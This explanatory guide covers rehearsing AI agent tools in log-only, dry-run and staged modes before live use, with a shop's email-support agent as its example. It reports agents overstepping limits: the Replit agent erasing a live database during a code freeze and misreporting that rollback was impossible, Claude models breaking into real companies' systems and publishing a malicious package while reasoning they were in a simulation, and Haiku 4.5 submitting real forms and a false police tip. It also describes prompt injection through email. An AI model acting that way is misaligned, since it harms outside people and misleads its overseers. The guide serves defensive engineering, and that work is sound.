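# Moving AI agent tools from log-only simulation to a first live connection

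## What happens between an agent's decision and a real effect?

An AI agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe the loop as plan, act, observe and repeat, and do not count a system without one as an agent. The loop lets a model do things that a chatbot can only write about, such as sending an email, changing a customer's record or issuing a refund. These changes outside the agent's own run are its side effects, and a mistake in one affects a real person or account. One precaution is to start the agent with tools that only record what it tried to do. People then study the record and connect the agent to real services in small steps.

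The owner of a small online shop might want an agent to answer the delivery questions that fill up the support mailbox. The agent would read each message, look up the order and write a reply. Its first live action would be to save that reply as a draft, which a person can correct, send or delete.

### One tool call, from model to mailbox

A customer writes to ask where her parcel is. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model her message, instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of arguments. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* states that the model by default determines when to call tools and how many to call. Here the model first calls a tool to look up the order, and the harness returns the result. The model's next output is another tool call, a short block of structured text containing the name "create_draft" and the arguments: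 the customer's address, a subject, the text of the reply and the ID of the message it answers.

At this point nothing in the mailbox has changed. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything on its own. The tool call is a request, and the harness reads it and determines whether to run it. If so, the harness passes the call to a connector, the component that turns a tool call into a request to an outside service.

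Google runs a connector of this kind for Gmail. It follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. In the sample request in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the body carries the tool's name and the model's arguments, and the header carries an access token, a credential that proves the sender may act on a particular Gmail account. The model has no part in the header. A team that builds its own connector would call Gmail's programming interface directly. In Google's *Method*, the reference page for creating drafts, the value "me" stands for the authenticated user, so the token can determine whose mailbox changes without relying on the model's text.

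Gmail stores the message with a "DRAFT" label. The connector returns only the draft's ID, the harness gives the ID to the model as the tool's result, and the loop repeats.

Some places to keep the token are much less safe than others. In an early design of its hosted agent service, Anthropic kept credentials in the same container, or walled-off computing environment, that ran the model's own code. *Scaling Managed Agents*, by Anthropic's engineers, explains that an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment through a prompt injection (text in the material an agent reads that makes it follow someone else's instructions). Anthropic then moved the tokens for outside tools into a vault. The model's tool call now goes to a proxy, which fetches the token and calls the service, and even the harness never handles the credential. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper on Cloudflare's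 blog, Silverlock proposes a token that works only with a second key, which the harness holds and the model never receives, so someone who steals only the token cannot use it.

Even if an agent never sees the token, it can still request any action that the connector will perform with it. This matters in a support mailbox, because strangers write most of what the agent reads. Google's *Configure the Gmail MCP server* warns against having an agent process email from unverified sources, since a message may hide instructions, but a shop that uses an agent to answer customers cannot follow that advice.

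### Able and permitted

An agent's tools and credentials often allow actions that its owner has not permitted, and harm happens when the agent takes one of them.

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, erased a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. The agent had been told repeatedly to respect a code freeze, but on day nine of an eleven-day project it ran a database command that deleted live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin course slides, gives the cause as "the freeze was words; the credentials were real". A single credential gave access to both the development database and the live one. The agent then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked.

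The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six security agencies from five countries, describes a similar hypothetical case. An agent that installs security patches has write access across the file system. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

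Telling an agent what it may not do does not reliably stop it. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, calls a prompt a request and not an enforcement mechanism. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) cites figures from a test with MCP tools. When only the prompt restrained the agents, the rate of unauthorised calls was between 48.5% and 68.5%. Adding a list of allowed tools to the prompt reduced it to between 4.0% and 37.0%. When a proxy filtered out the forbidden tools before the model could discover them, the rate was zero, as expected, because the model had no forbidden tools left to call.

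Google lists nine tools for its Gmail connector, including ones to search mail, apply labels and create drafts, but none that sends mail. An agent with this connector and no other route to the outside cannot email a customer, even if a hidden instruction persuades it to try. The connector's token may still allow more than the nine tools do, so tools and credentials need separate limits.

Engineers use the term blast radius for the most harm an agent could do with its access before someone stops it. With those nine tools, the shop's agent could read private messages, mix up the labels and leave wrong drafts that an employee might send. If it also had a tool that sends mail, it could send a false delivery promise to every customer in the mailbox. The harm also depends on how quickly the agent is stopped, and Silverlock points out that alarms and rate limits built around human activity may react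 too slowly to an agent.

Side effects also differ in whether anyone can undo them. Anyone with access to the mailbox can delete a draft, for example. *Faramesh* (2026) treats execution in general as producing irreversible side effects, which is about right for a sent email but too strong for a draft.

### The authority loop

In *AgentCap*, Suresh and Gao (2026) trace the problem to two decisions that agents commonly merge: which action to take, and whether anyone has authorised it. The remedy is to move the second decision from the model to a chain of checks in ordinary software. "Authority loop" is a convenient name for that chain, but the field has not settled on a term. Suresh and Gao use "runtime authorization", *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses "commit-time authorization", and *Faramesh* uses "execution control plane". In their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic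 AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) call the checkpoints "assurance hooks". Jing divides the work among four roles: planner, policy gate, executor and auditor. These terms are not exact synonyms. Commit-time authorization, for instance, concerns the moment when the effect becomes final. The sequence in UT Austin's slides comes closest to the eight steps here.

| Step | What it decides | In the shop's mailbox |
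|---|---|---|
| Propose | Which exact action to put forward | The model requests a draft reply to one message |
| Validate | Whether the request is well formed and its targets exist | The harness checks the address format and finds the original message |
| Check policy | Whether this agent may request this action | A rule allows drafts and refuses refunds |
| Approve | Whether someone with authority accepts this exact action | The owner accepts this text for this customer |
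| Recheck | Whether the facts behind the approval still hold | Nobody has answered the customer in the meantime |
| Execute | Whether the approved request, and no other, goes out | The connector sends it once, with the credential |
| Record | What counts as evidence afterwards | Software outside the model stores the approval, the request and the draft's ID |
| Verify | Whether the intended change took place | The harness reads the draft back and compares it |

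Validation checks whether a request is well formed, while policy determines whether it is allowed. For example, the draft tool in Google's connector has a field for blind copies. If a hidden instruction in an email leads the model to put a stranger's address there, the request is still well formed and passes validation, but a policy rule against blind copies stops it. The shop can also keep the model from filling in such fields at all. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their code already has, and the harness already has a record of which customer it is answering.

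A person does not have to approve every step. In the UT Austin slides, an agent can read automatically, and only consequential acts such as sending email need a person to approve the exact action. Silverlock warns that people who must approve everything start to click by reflex. Whoever approves, the approval must be for an intent, meaning the exact action with its target, content and preconditions. A goal such as "Answer the delivery questions" is not specific enough, because two people could read it quite differently. In UT Austin's sample code, an approval contains a digital fingerprint of the intent, expires after fifteen minutes and works only once.

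The recheck is needed because circumstances can change while a draft waits for approval. For example, a colleague may phone the customer in the meantime. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* describes the general pattern, in which an agent relies on an approval it saw earlier and completes a task that is no longer authorised. The paper proposes putting the last check inside the component that makes the change permanent, so that the check and the change happen as one operation. A shop that uses Gmail cannot add such a check to Gmail itself. Its harness can recheck just before sending the request, which leaves a small gap between the check and the change.

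The last two steps must not depend on what the agent reports, because the report can be false, as the Replit agent's was about the rollback. Software outside the model produces the record, or receipt, and verification means checking the mailbox itself. Google's tool returns only an ID, so the shop must make another request to check whether the saved draft has the right recipient and text.

### Where to cut the chain

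To rehearse safely, someone has to break the chain before the effect. There are several places to do it:

- The harness can record the tool call and return an invented result, without ever calling the connector. This is a log-only run.
- The connector can build the complete request and then not send it.
- The owner can withhold the credential, or supply one for a sandbox account, which is a real account that holds nothing of value.
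- A network rule can block the route to the mail service.

A line in the prompt such as "this is a test, send nothing" does not belong on the list, since it leaves every connection in place. Silverlock wants enforcement in both the harness and the network because they fail differently: the network's rules should still stop a request that gets past a bug in the harness. A cut in the shop's harness also won't stop some tools, including web search and web fetch, because they run on Anthropic's own servers and have usually finished by the time the customer's software receives the call.

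Stopping the call early is safer, but it leaves more steps untested. A run that stops in the harness doesn't show whether the token works or whether Gmail will accept the request. This is why testing usually moves through stages. The shop would start with a log-only run, then test on a harmless target, such as a spare mailbox where real drafts appear but no customer is involved. The agent would then get one live action on the real account, and wider access only later, if at all.

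GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide for automated workflows, recommends similar stages. The workflow first only produces reports, then previews its proposed changes, then makes real changes to a non-production target if the write path needs testing, and finally runs in production. The preview shows what the workflow would do, while the non-production stage tests whether the write works correctly. GitHub calls this non-production stage "shadow evaluation", which can confuse readers who use "shadow mode" to mean running an agent on real incoming work while blocking every side effect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies also recommend phased deployment, expanding access in steps and reducing it after failures. All of this is advice, without measurements of how much harm the order prevents.

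### Older practice, and what an agent changes

The stages are older than AI agents. "Make", a long-established program that builds software from a file of commands, has a dry-run option that prints the commands without executing them, although the GNU manual says that lines beginning with a plus sign still run. In a shadow deployment, a new version of a service receives a copy of real traffic while users still get the old version's answers. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on Martin Fowler's website, defines a gradual release as one in which a small group of users gets the new version before everyone else. Google's *Canarying Releases* adds that small releases are easier to roll back.

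A dry run of "make" is informative because somebody wrote the commands beforehand. An agent instead picks each action after seeing the previous result, so an invented result in a log-only run can lead it to take actions it would not take with real data. Qi and colleagues note that a minor error early in such a sequence can cascade into a high-impact action.

An agent may also choose differently on the same input. Jing gave three language models 150 cases, five times each, and asked whether a privileged computer operation should go ahead. The models ran at temperature 0, which is supposed to minimize randomness, yet repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time. A narrower job, like answering delivery questions, may well be more consistent, but an agent that makes six choices in a row has six chances to diverge. The Australian Signals Directorate names several causes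 besides randomness in the model, including differences in the surrounding context and changes in the environment. Two customers who send the shop the same question on the same day may set off different lookups and get different drafts.

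## How does a log-only run work?

In a log-only run, the model gets the same instructions and tools as in live use, but the harness answers every tool call itself. The shop's owner can read every reply the agent tried to save, and the mailbox stays unchanged.

### Inside the harness

For each tool call, the harness checks the arguments, checks the shop's policy, picks a substitute result and saves a record. Only then does the model get its answer. In pseudocode:

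```
function handle(call, run):
    problem = validate(call)
    if no problem: verdict = check_policy(call)

    if problem:                       result = error(problem)
    else if verdict is "deny":        result = error("policy refused this call")
    else if call is "look_up_order":  result = stored_copy_of_order(call)
    else if call is "create_draft":   result = { id: made_up_id() }
    else:                             result = error("tool not available")

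    save_record(run, call, problem, verdict, result, executed = false)
    return result
```

No line here calls the connector, so a bug in the policy check cannot put a draft in the mailbox. The rest of the program may still reach outside systems another way, which needs its own tests. If the harness fails to save the record, it should stop the run, because the record is the run's only output.

The last "else" covers any tool that has no substitute. It returns an error instead of calling the real tool. Some toolkits make it easy to call the real tool by mistake. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, has a component that replaces tools with answers from a language model. It replaces all tools by default, but if a developer gives it a list of tools to replace, it leaves the others real, so an empty list replaces none. If a team uses such a list and later adds a refund tool without listing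 it, the next rehearsal could pay out real refunds.

The harness has to validate calls more strictly than the service's own list of fields requires. In Google's draft tool, the recipient, subject and body are all optional, so an empty draft fits the list. The list also includes a field for attachments, although Google notes that the tool cannot yet create drafts with them. A harness that checked only the list would report success for a draft with an attachment, which the real tool cannot make. Google also accepts only bare email addresses, without the customer's name in front, and the harness can apply the same rule.

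The policy check should run exactly as it would in live use. ai-tool-guard's *Simulation and Dry-Run* describes a software library whose dry run still evaluates the rules and records each decision, skipping only the tool itself. When a rule blocks a call, the model should get the refusal, because its next step depends on it. If a rule blocks the agent from adding a blind-copy address but the harness reports success, the owner won't find out whether the agent would have dropped the address or looked for a way around the rule.

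In this version, a call that would need the owner's approval in live use gets its substitute result immediately, and the record includes the approval requirement. The run therefore covers the first three steps of the authority loop (propose, validate, check policy) but not approval, the recheck, execution or verification.

For one draft reply, the record might look like this:

```
{
  "run": "rehearsal-07",
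  "time": "2026-12-01T09:14:22Z",
  "versions": { "model": "m-3", "prompt": "p-12", "policy": "v-4" },
  "incoming_message": "msg-1042",
  "tool": "create_draft",
  "arguments": {
    "to": ["customer@example.com"],
    "subject": "Re: Where is my parcel?",
    "body": "Hello, your parcel left our warehouse on Monday
             and should reach you on Thursday.",
    "replyToMessageId": "msg-1042"
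  },
  "validation": "passed",
  "policy": { "verdict": "needs approval", "rule": "support-drafts" },
  "executed": false,
  "result_source": "placeholder",
  "result_returned": { "id": "r5520917" }
}
```

Without the "executed" and "result_source" fields, someone who reads the entry in six months could take it as evidence that the draft exists. The model receives neither field, only the made-up ID in the same form that Google's tool would return. The entry includes version numbers because the owner will change the prompt and the rules between runs, and will want to know which version produced a bad reply.

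The log also contains customers' addresses and messages, so it needs the same protection as the mailbox. Qi and colleagues recommend redacting or minimising personal data in agents' logs where necessary. The shop can't redact everything, because a reviewer needs to see the address to check that a reply has the right recipient.

### What the agent gets back

The harness can answer the agent in several ways, and they differ mostly in how much of the system the run exercises.

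| Substitute | What the run exercises | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed placeholder | The agent's choice of action and arguments, and the harness's checks | What the agent does with real data |
| Recorded response | The same, plus the agent's handling of a genuine past answer | Requests for which nobody recorded an answer |
| Result invented by another model | Longer sequences, including requests that nobody foresaw | Whether the service would really answer that way |
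| The service's own dry-run option | The connector, the network route, the service's validation and sometimes the credential's permissions | The change itself, and any later step that depends on it |
| Sandbox account | The whole path, up to a real saved draft | The real account's data, settings and permissions |

A fixed placeholder is enough for the draft, because Google's tool returns only an ID and the agent has little left to do afterwards. It doesn't work for the order lookup, because the agent needs the delivery date to write its reply. ai-tool-guard's placeholder contains only the tool's name, its arguments and a note that this is a dry run. The note also reveals that the run is a test, which may change the model's behavior.

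For the lookup, the shop could save real answers from its order system and return the stored one whenever the agent asks for that order. This works only if the agent's requests match the recordings. If the agent searches by the customer's email address one day and the order number the next, the harness may have no recording to return. It should then return an error rather than the nearest match, which could describe another customer's parcel.

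ai-tool-guard also has a replay function, which is easy to mistake for this technique. It takes a list of recorded tool calls and runs them through a policy, without any model or any results. If the shop wants to tighten a rule, it can replay last month's draft requests and see which ones the new rule would refuse. In the documentation's example, a rule against reading sensitive files stops one call out of three. The replay uses only the policy rules and skips approval handlers, rate limits, injection detectors and output filters. It also cannot show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal.

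Another option is to have a second language model invent the results, as Strands Agents' *Tool Simulation* describes for one toolkit. The developer declares the tool's name, its inputs and the format of its output. When the agent calls the tool, a model writes an answer in that format instead of running the real function. In one example, which is close to the shop's case, a customer asks where order 12345 is, and the simulator makes up a status and an estimated delivery date.

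Invented answers can contradict each other. One call might report that a parcel has shipped, and the next that the customer cancelled the order. Strands Agents deals with this by letting related tools share a history, which the simulating model receives with each call. By default the history keeps only the last 20 calls, so a long run can lose the facts it started with. A developer can also describe the starting situation in words, or supply summary statistics from real data without exposing the data itself. Strands Agents' *ToolSimulator* argues that fixed mock answers break down when work takes several turns. It promotes the developers' own product, but the point holds for the order lookup, where the agent's second question often depends on the first answer. However, an invented delivery date can be plausible and still unlike anything the shop's order system would return.

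These methods work well together. The pseudocode above uses stored copies for the order lookup and a placeholder for the draft, which is probably enough for a job as narrow as the shop's.

### Dry-run options

Some services offer a dry run, in which the connector sends the complete request with an extra setting and the service checks it but stops before making the change. This tests more than a substitute in the harness does, but if the connector leaves out the setting, the service makes the change for real. Google's draft tool has no such setting, so the shop cannot test a draft this way. For services that do, the main question is whether a successful dry run means that the credential has the right permissions.

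Twilio's *Sandbox Mode* describes a setting in its email service that checks the form, type and shape of a request to send email but never delivers the message. Twilio mentions no permission check, so a successful request is not evidence that the credential is allowed to send email. The service also returns a success code of 200 instead of the usual 202 and produces no delivery events, so a program that waits for such an event will not get one.

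Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a dry run that does check permissions in Kinesis Data Streams, which carries streams of records between programs. According to AWS's *Test your permissions and request inputs with dry run*, the service also checks the parameters and whether the target exists, without reading or writing any data. AWS introduced the option in September 2026. Before that, customers tested their permissions by sending requests designed to fail, for example because the data exceeded the size limit. If AWS changed the limit, such a request could succeed and write unwanted records into the live stream, according to AWS's *Amazon Kinesis Data Streams now supports a dry run feature* (2026).

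In Classmethod's *I Tried Out "DryRun," the New Feature* (2026), an engineer at a Japanese cloud consultancy tested the option with three sets of permissions. The stream was still empty after 176 dry runs. With read-only permission, a dry run of a read succeeded and a dry run of a write on the same stream failed, so each action needs its own dry run. If a customer encrypts the stream with its own key, the dry run does not check permission to use that key, so a write could pass the dry run and then fail when run live.

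Dry-run results are easy to misread. Kinesis reports a successful dry run as an error called "DryRunOperationException", and Classmethod found that on the command line success and refusal both ended with exit code 254. A harness that treats every error as a failure would record successful dry runs as failures. The option also has a low rate limit. When the engineer sent 60 small real writes in quick succession, all of them succeeded, but Kinesis rejected 28 of 60 dry runs sent the same way. AWS's encryption key service has a similar option, which also checks permissions. AWS's *Testing your permissions* says that dry runs there cost the same as normal requests and appear in the same activity log, so anyone who counts real actions from that log has to filter out the dry runs.

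Microsoft's *Bicep What-If* documents a command that previews changes to cloud infrastructure. By default, the command checks whether the user has permission to make all the changes. The user can instead choose a level that checks only for permission to read, or one that checks only the file's syntax. At either of these levels, the command can succeed for someone who has no permission to make the changes. Its predictions also contain what Microsoft calls noise, such as properties listed as deleted that will actually stay the same.

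AIP.dev, a collection of Google's design rules for programming interfaces, is stricter. It requires a validate-only request to go through the same permission checks as a live one, and to fail if the live one would fail. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, comes close. Under its *KEP-576* (2018), a server-side dry run does everything a normal request does except store the result. A request to create an object that already exists therefore gets the real error. The response leaves randomly generated IDs empty because the real request would produce different ones. An agent that needs the new object's ID for its next step therefore cannot continue. Kubernetes also lets outside programs help check a request, and these programs might have side effects. If one of them has not declared support for dry runs, Kubernetes rejects the dry run.

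### From reports to direct writes

GitHub's rollout guide is one of the few official descriptions of moving from simulation to live use in stages. The guide is for GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on software projects, for example to sort bug reports or propose code changes. GitHub (2026) opened the system for public preview in June.

The system works a little like a log-only run even when it is live. The agent has read-only permissions by default. When it requests a write, such as posting a comment, one component records the request in a file. A separate process with more privileges then validates the request and carries it out. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* describes this design, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains its principles, which include vetting all writes and not trusting agents with secrets. Because the write happens in another process,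 the agent should see much the same thing in a preview as it does live. The shop could copy this design by having its harness queue the drafts and save them after the agent has finished.

The guide's four stages are report-only, staged, shadow evaluation and direct writes. GitHub's *Staged Mode* explains how previews work in the staged step. After a developer adds one line to the workflow's configuration, the workflow runs in full, including the model's analysis, but GitHub skips every write and puts a preview in the run's summary. The sample preview lists two issues (GitHub's term for bug reports and tasks), each with its title, text, labels and assigned people, followed by a note that the run created nothing. For a proposed code change, the preview includes the changed lines.

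Developers can also set staged mode separately for each type of output. For example, a workflow can preview its code changes while posting real comments, and the shop could preview drafts while letting the agent apply real labels. The setting for one type overrides the setting for the whole workflow. A workflow with staged mode on overall may therefore still make some real changes, so a reviewer has to check the setting for each type.

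For custom outputs, such as a job that posts to Slack, a workplace chat service, GitHub passes the job a flag to signal staged mode, and the job's own code must check the flag and stop. If the developer forgets this check, the job will post real messages during a preview. The Kubernetes rule is safer because it blocks a dry run when a component does not support one.

GitHub considers staged mode sufficient when the main risk is a bad decision. It recommends shadow evaluation, which makes real writes to a non-production target, when several runs might collide or create duplicates, when maintainers need to inspect the finished result, or when a workflow must write to several repositories with different permissions. Duplicates are a realistic worry for the shop. Google marks its draft tool as not idempotent, meaning that repeating the same call can create a second draft. If two runs start from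 one customer's message, the shop can check a spare mailbox to see whether two drafts appear. GitHub also advises keeping the target small and disposable so it doesn't become a second system that people rely on.

### Shadow mode

GitHub suggests triggering a staged workflow with a real event, reviewing the preview, adjusting the prompt and repeating until the output looks right. This is shadow mode because the incoming work is real and the side effects are blocked. At the shop, the staff would keep answering customers. A separate program would pass a copy of each delivery question to the agent, which would look up the order and request a draft. The harness would record the request, and the owner would later compare it with the reply the employee sent.

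Unlike a rehearsal on made-up messages, a log-only run on real messages tests the agent on what customers actually ask, including in messages that are badly written or contain three questions. It also exposes real customer data to the agent. The separate program limits that exposure by giving the agent copies of selected messages, so the agent needs no credential for the mailbox.

The comparison depends on saving each answer when the agent gives it. GitHub's guide advises developers to store explicit predictions at decision time and not to reconstruct them from logs. Suppose the agent writes on Monday that a parcel will arrive on Thursday, which matches the order system, and on Wednesday the carrier reports a delay. If the owner tries on Friday to work out what the agent would have answered, the order system will include the delay, which the agent didn't know about on Monday. Running the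 agent again doesn't help either, since it may answer differently even on the same input. The sample record above is sufficient because it holds the full text of the reply and the time, while a technical log that only noted a successful call to "create_draft" would not be enough.

However, an employee's reply is not always the right answer. GitHub advises recording the source of each correction, including whether it was a person or an automated process and whether it is trustworthy. If a busy employee sends everyone a standard "we are looking into it," the agent's more specific reply may be better, and the owner should not count the difference as the agent's error.

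### When "log-only" lets the action happen

Some products use "log-only" for almost the opposite arrangement. One is Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a set of AWS services for running agents. Its Policy component, which became generally available in March 2026, checks agents' tool calls against rules. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (AWS, 2026) describes a gateway that intercepts the traffic between an agent and its tools and has a policy engine evaluate each request.

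The policy engine has a setting called LOG_ONLY. According to AWS's *GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration*, the engine then records whether it would have allowed or denied each call, but does not enforce the decision. An action may therefore still happen under this setting, unlike in a log-only run, where the harness records the action without carrying it out.

AgentCore has two controls with this name. One applies to the whole engine and offers ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY, and the other applies to a single policy and offers ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* sets out the four combinations. For a policy that forbids sending email, they work out as follows:

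| Engine | Policy | Does this policy stop the email? |
|---|---|---|
| ENFORCE | ACTIVE | Yes |
| ENFORCE | LOG_ONLY | No, although another active policy may still stop it |
| LOG_ONLY | ACTIVE | No |
| LOG_ONLY | LOG_ONLY | No |

The third row is the most surprising because the gateway doesn't act on the verdict even though the policy is set to ACTIVE. The engine's setting takes precedence over the policy's.

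The feature is useful for its intended purpose. Suppose the shop's agent is already live and the owner wants to add a rule against blind copies. A mistake in the rule could block legitimate drafts. If the owner keeps the engine enforcing and sets only the new rule to LOG_ONLY, they can see what the rule would do to real requests before switching it on.

The main metric to watch is LogOnlyDecisionFlips, which counts the requests whose outcome the policy would have changed. Another metric, LogOnlyMatches, counts every request that triggered the policy, including those that an active policy had already denied. According to AWS, if decision flips stay at zero, the new policy will not block current traffic. But the count also stays at zero if a typing error prevents the rule from matching anything, so the owner should send a test request that the rule ought to catch. A third metric shows when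 the engine evaluated a request only in part, in which case the other counts may be too low. The engine tests each log-only policy separately from other log-only policies, so the counts do not predict what happens if the owner switches on two new rules together.

AWS recommends starting in LOG_ONLY to avoid unintended denials and disruption to live traffic. That makes sense for an agent that people already trust. For a new agent with a real credential, the bigger danger is an unwanted action, which LOG_ONLY does not prevent.

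Suppose the shop has built its own connector with two tools, "create_draft" and "send_email", and put it behind an AgentCore gateway. The credential allows both actions. The only policy permits drafts, and the policy engine denies anything that isn't explicitly permitted, so sending is forbidden. The owner wants a rehearsal with no real effects, finds a setting called LOG_ONLY and applies it to the engine.

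A customer then writes that her parcel is late and that she needs written confirmation of a refund today. The agent calls "send_email" with a message promising the refund. The engine evaluates the call and records the verdict "deny". Because the engine is in LOG_ONLY mode, the gateway still passes the call on. The connector adds the credential, the mail service accepts the request, and the customer gets a promise that nobody at the shop has approved. The next morning, the owner sees "deny" for that call in the log, and it looks as if the policy stopped the email.

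Switching the engine to ENFORCE would have stopped this email, but the agent's permitted drafts would still have appeared in the real mailbox. To make the run a rehearsal, the shop has to replace the tools themselves with substitutes, as in the pseudocode. The sample record keeps "policy" and "executed" in separate fields because a call may have gone out despite a "deny" verdict.

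## How do you know the simulation cannot reach the real world?

A log-only harness answers every tool call that reaches it, but the machine it runs on may still be online, and one of its files may hold a working token. An agent that can run code or open web pages may find both. The shop's agent has only two substitute tools and can't search for them, but leftover live code in the harness could use the connection and the token by mistake. To isolate the rehearsal, the owner has to make sure the machine has no credential that the real service accepts and no network route to that service. Telling the model that it is in a simulation doesn't remove the credential or the route.

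### Four tests that were online

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests in which Claude models got into the systems of three outside organisations. In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a made-up company's machine. The prompts said that this was a simulation and that Claude had no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the tests, and neither company knew the connection was open.

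Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched a real company's website. In four runs it got into the real company's systems instead, including a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. An unreleased research model couldn't reach its target either, and broke into an unrelated company's application. On September 9, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it could not abort its task.

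Anthropic had started looking for incidents because OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a sealed test through a previously unknown software flaw. The Claude models didn't need to escape, because their tests already had internet access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the first three incidents within a day or so. That search, which used an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation group, and found the fourth incident in it. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

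When Anthropic tried to contact the first three victims, the two organisations it reached had not detected anything either. Only six of the 141,006 runs in the first review led to an intrusion, so a team could rehearse over an open connection for a long time without seeing anything wrong.

### What the prompt did

Telling the models that they had no internet access did not disconnect them, and it may have made them less careful. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that the false statement may have contributed to the models' doubts that the systems they reached were real.

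In its August 31 guidance for outside testers, Anthropic recommends phrasing boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". An instruction doesn't become false when someone misconfigures the network. It is still weak protection, though. When Anthropic later replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run, a reminder of the task's limits lost much of its effect within three turns. The shop's prompt can reasonably include "save drafts only", but it should not include "no real customer will see this". If that claim turns out to be wrong, it gives the agent a reason to ignore the evidence.

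### Bad isolation or bad conduct?

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, because the models had arguably good reason to believe that everything they met was part of the exercise. In September, after a closer analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have relied on Claude's statements about its beliefs to make such strong claims about what it believed. Anthropic now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on and for being willing to risk harm to finish a task. It still held that the incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

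The models' different reactions support the second explanation, because a misconfigured network cannot account for them. Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and continued. The research model stopped its attack when it worked out that the target was real, although in later replays it usually carried on.

Both explanations can be true, but they call for different fixes. Anthropic can change how it trains its models, but a shop that pays to use someone else's model has to work on the machine and the credentials instead. The shop also faces less risk. The test models ran without the cyber safeguards included in the released products, and Anthropic considers this behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

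### Practice forms and real ones

A later set of cases is closer to the shop's situation because many began with everyday web tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) lists four kinds of behavior, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier incidents and found minimal real-world impact.

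Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* summarises two of the form cases. In one, an unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form to fill in. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission. Such an instruction only works if the agent can tell which step is last, and the model submitted anyway, several times, because it expected another confirmation page.

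Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder while performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting a form.

Anthropic responded partly by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the company also dropped some public tests, moved others offline, and rebuilt others so their tasks don't reach live websites.

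### Credentials

In its August guidance, Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to follow stricter practices, but gives no figures on how well they work. The guidance is for cybersecurity tests, but a small shop can adapt much of it.

One check is to search the test environment for live credentials. Mythos 5 found credentials in its environment that gave it access to the real internet, and it had used them by action 30 of nearly 1,900. On the shop's machine, a live token might be in a settings file, an old version of the code, or the saved login of whoever set the machine up. The customers' messages are worth searching too, since they might contain a password-reset link, which works for anyone who opens it.

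Someone should search for tokens from inside the environment, with the same access as the harness and the agent. They should then try each token on the real service from another machine, with a harmless request such as asking which account the token belongs to. The service should refuse them all. If it accepts one, the owner should revoke that token, since deleting the copy in the environment leaves it valid.

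Removing stray tokens doesn't help if the test harness can fetch a new one, so test and live systems need separate token stores. In the Replit case, a single credential gave access to both the development database and the live one. A shared store with a "test" or "live" setting is only a little better, because one typing error can give the harness a live token. With two stores, the harness has no permission to read the live store. The owner can check this by requesting the live token by its exact name from the test machine. The request should fail.

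The same applies to a proxy that adds the credential itself, like the one Anthropic built for its hosted agents. If the live proxy accepts requests from the test machine, a rehearsal could change the real mailbox even if the test machine has no token. The owner should send the live proxy a request from the test machine and check that the proxy rejects it.

### The network

The network should block all outgoing traffic except to destinations on a short list. Under Anthropic's guidance, a test environment has one outside connection, to the interface the harness uses to reach the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the environment. A list of forbidden destinations would be much weaker because someone has to anticipate each one, and before the October cases few people would have thought to include a police tip form.

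Even a list with one allowed domain can allow too much. Google serves the Gmail API and its Gemini models from the same parent domain. If the shop uses a Gemini model and allows the whole domain, it also allows connections to Gmail.

The shop's network rules also cannot stop tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search, so the shop has to leave these tools out of its requests to the model. It can test this by telling the agent to open a page on the shop's website and then checking the site's log for a visit.

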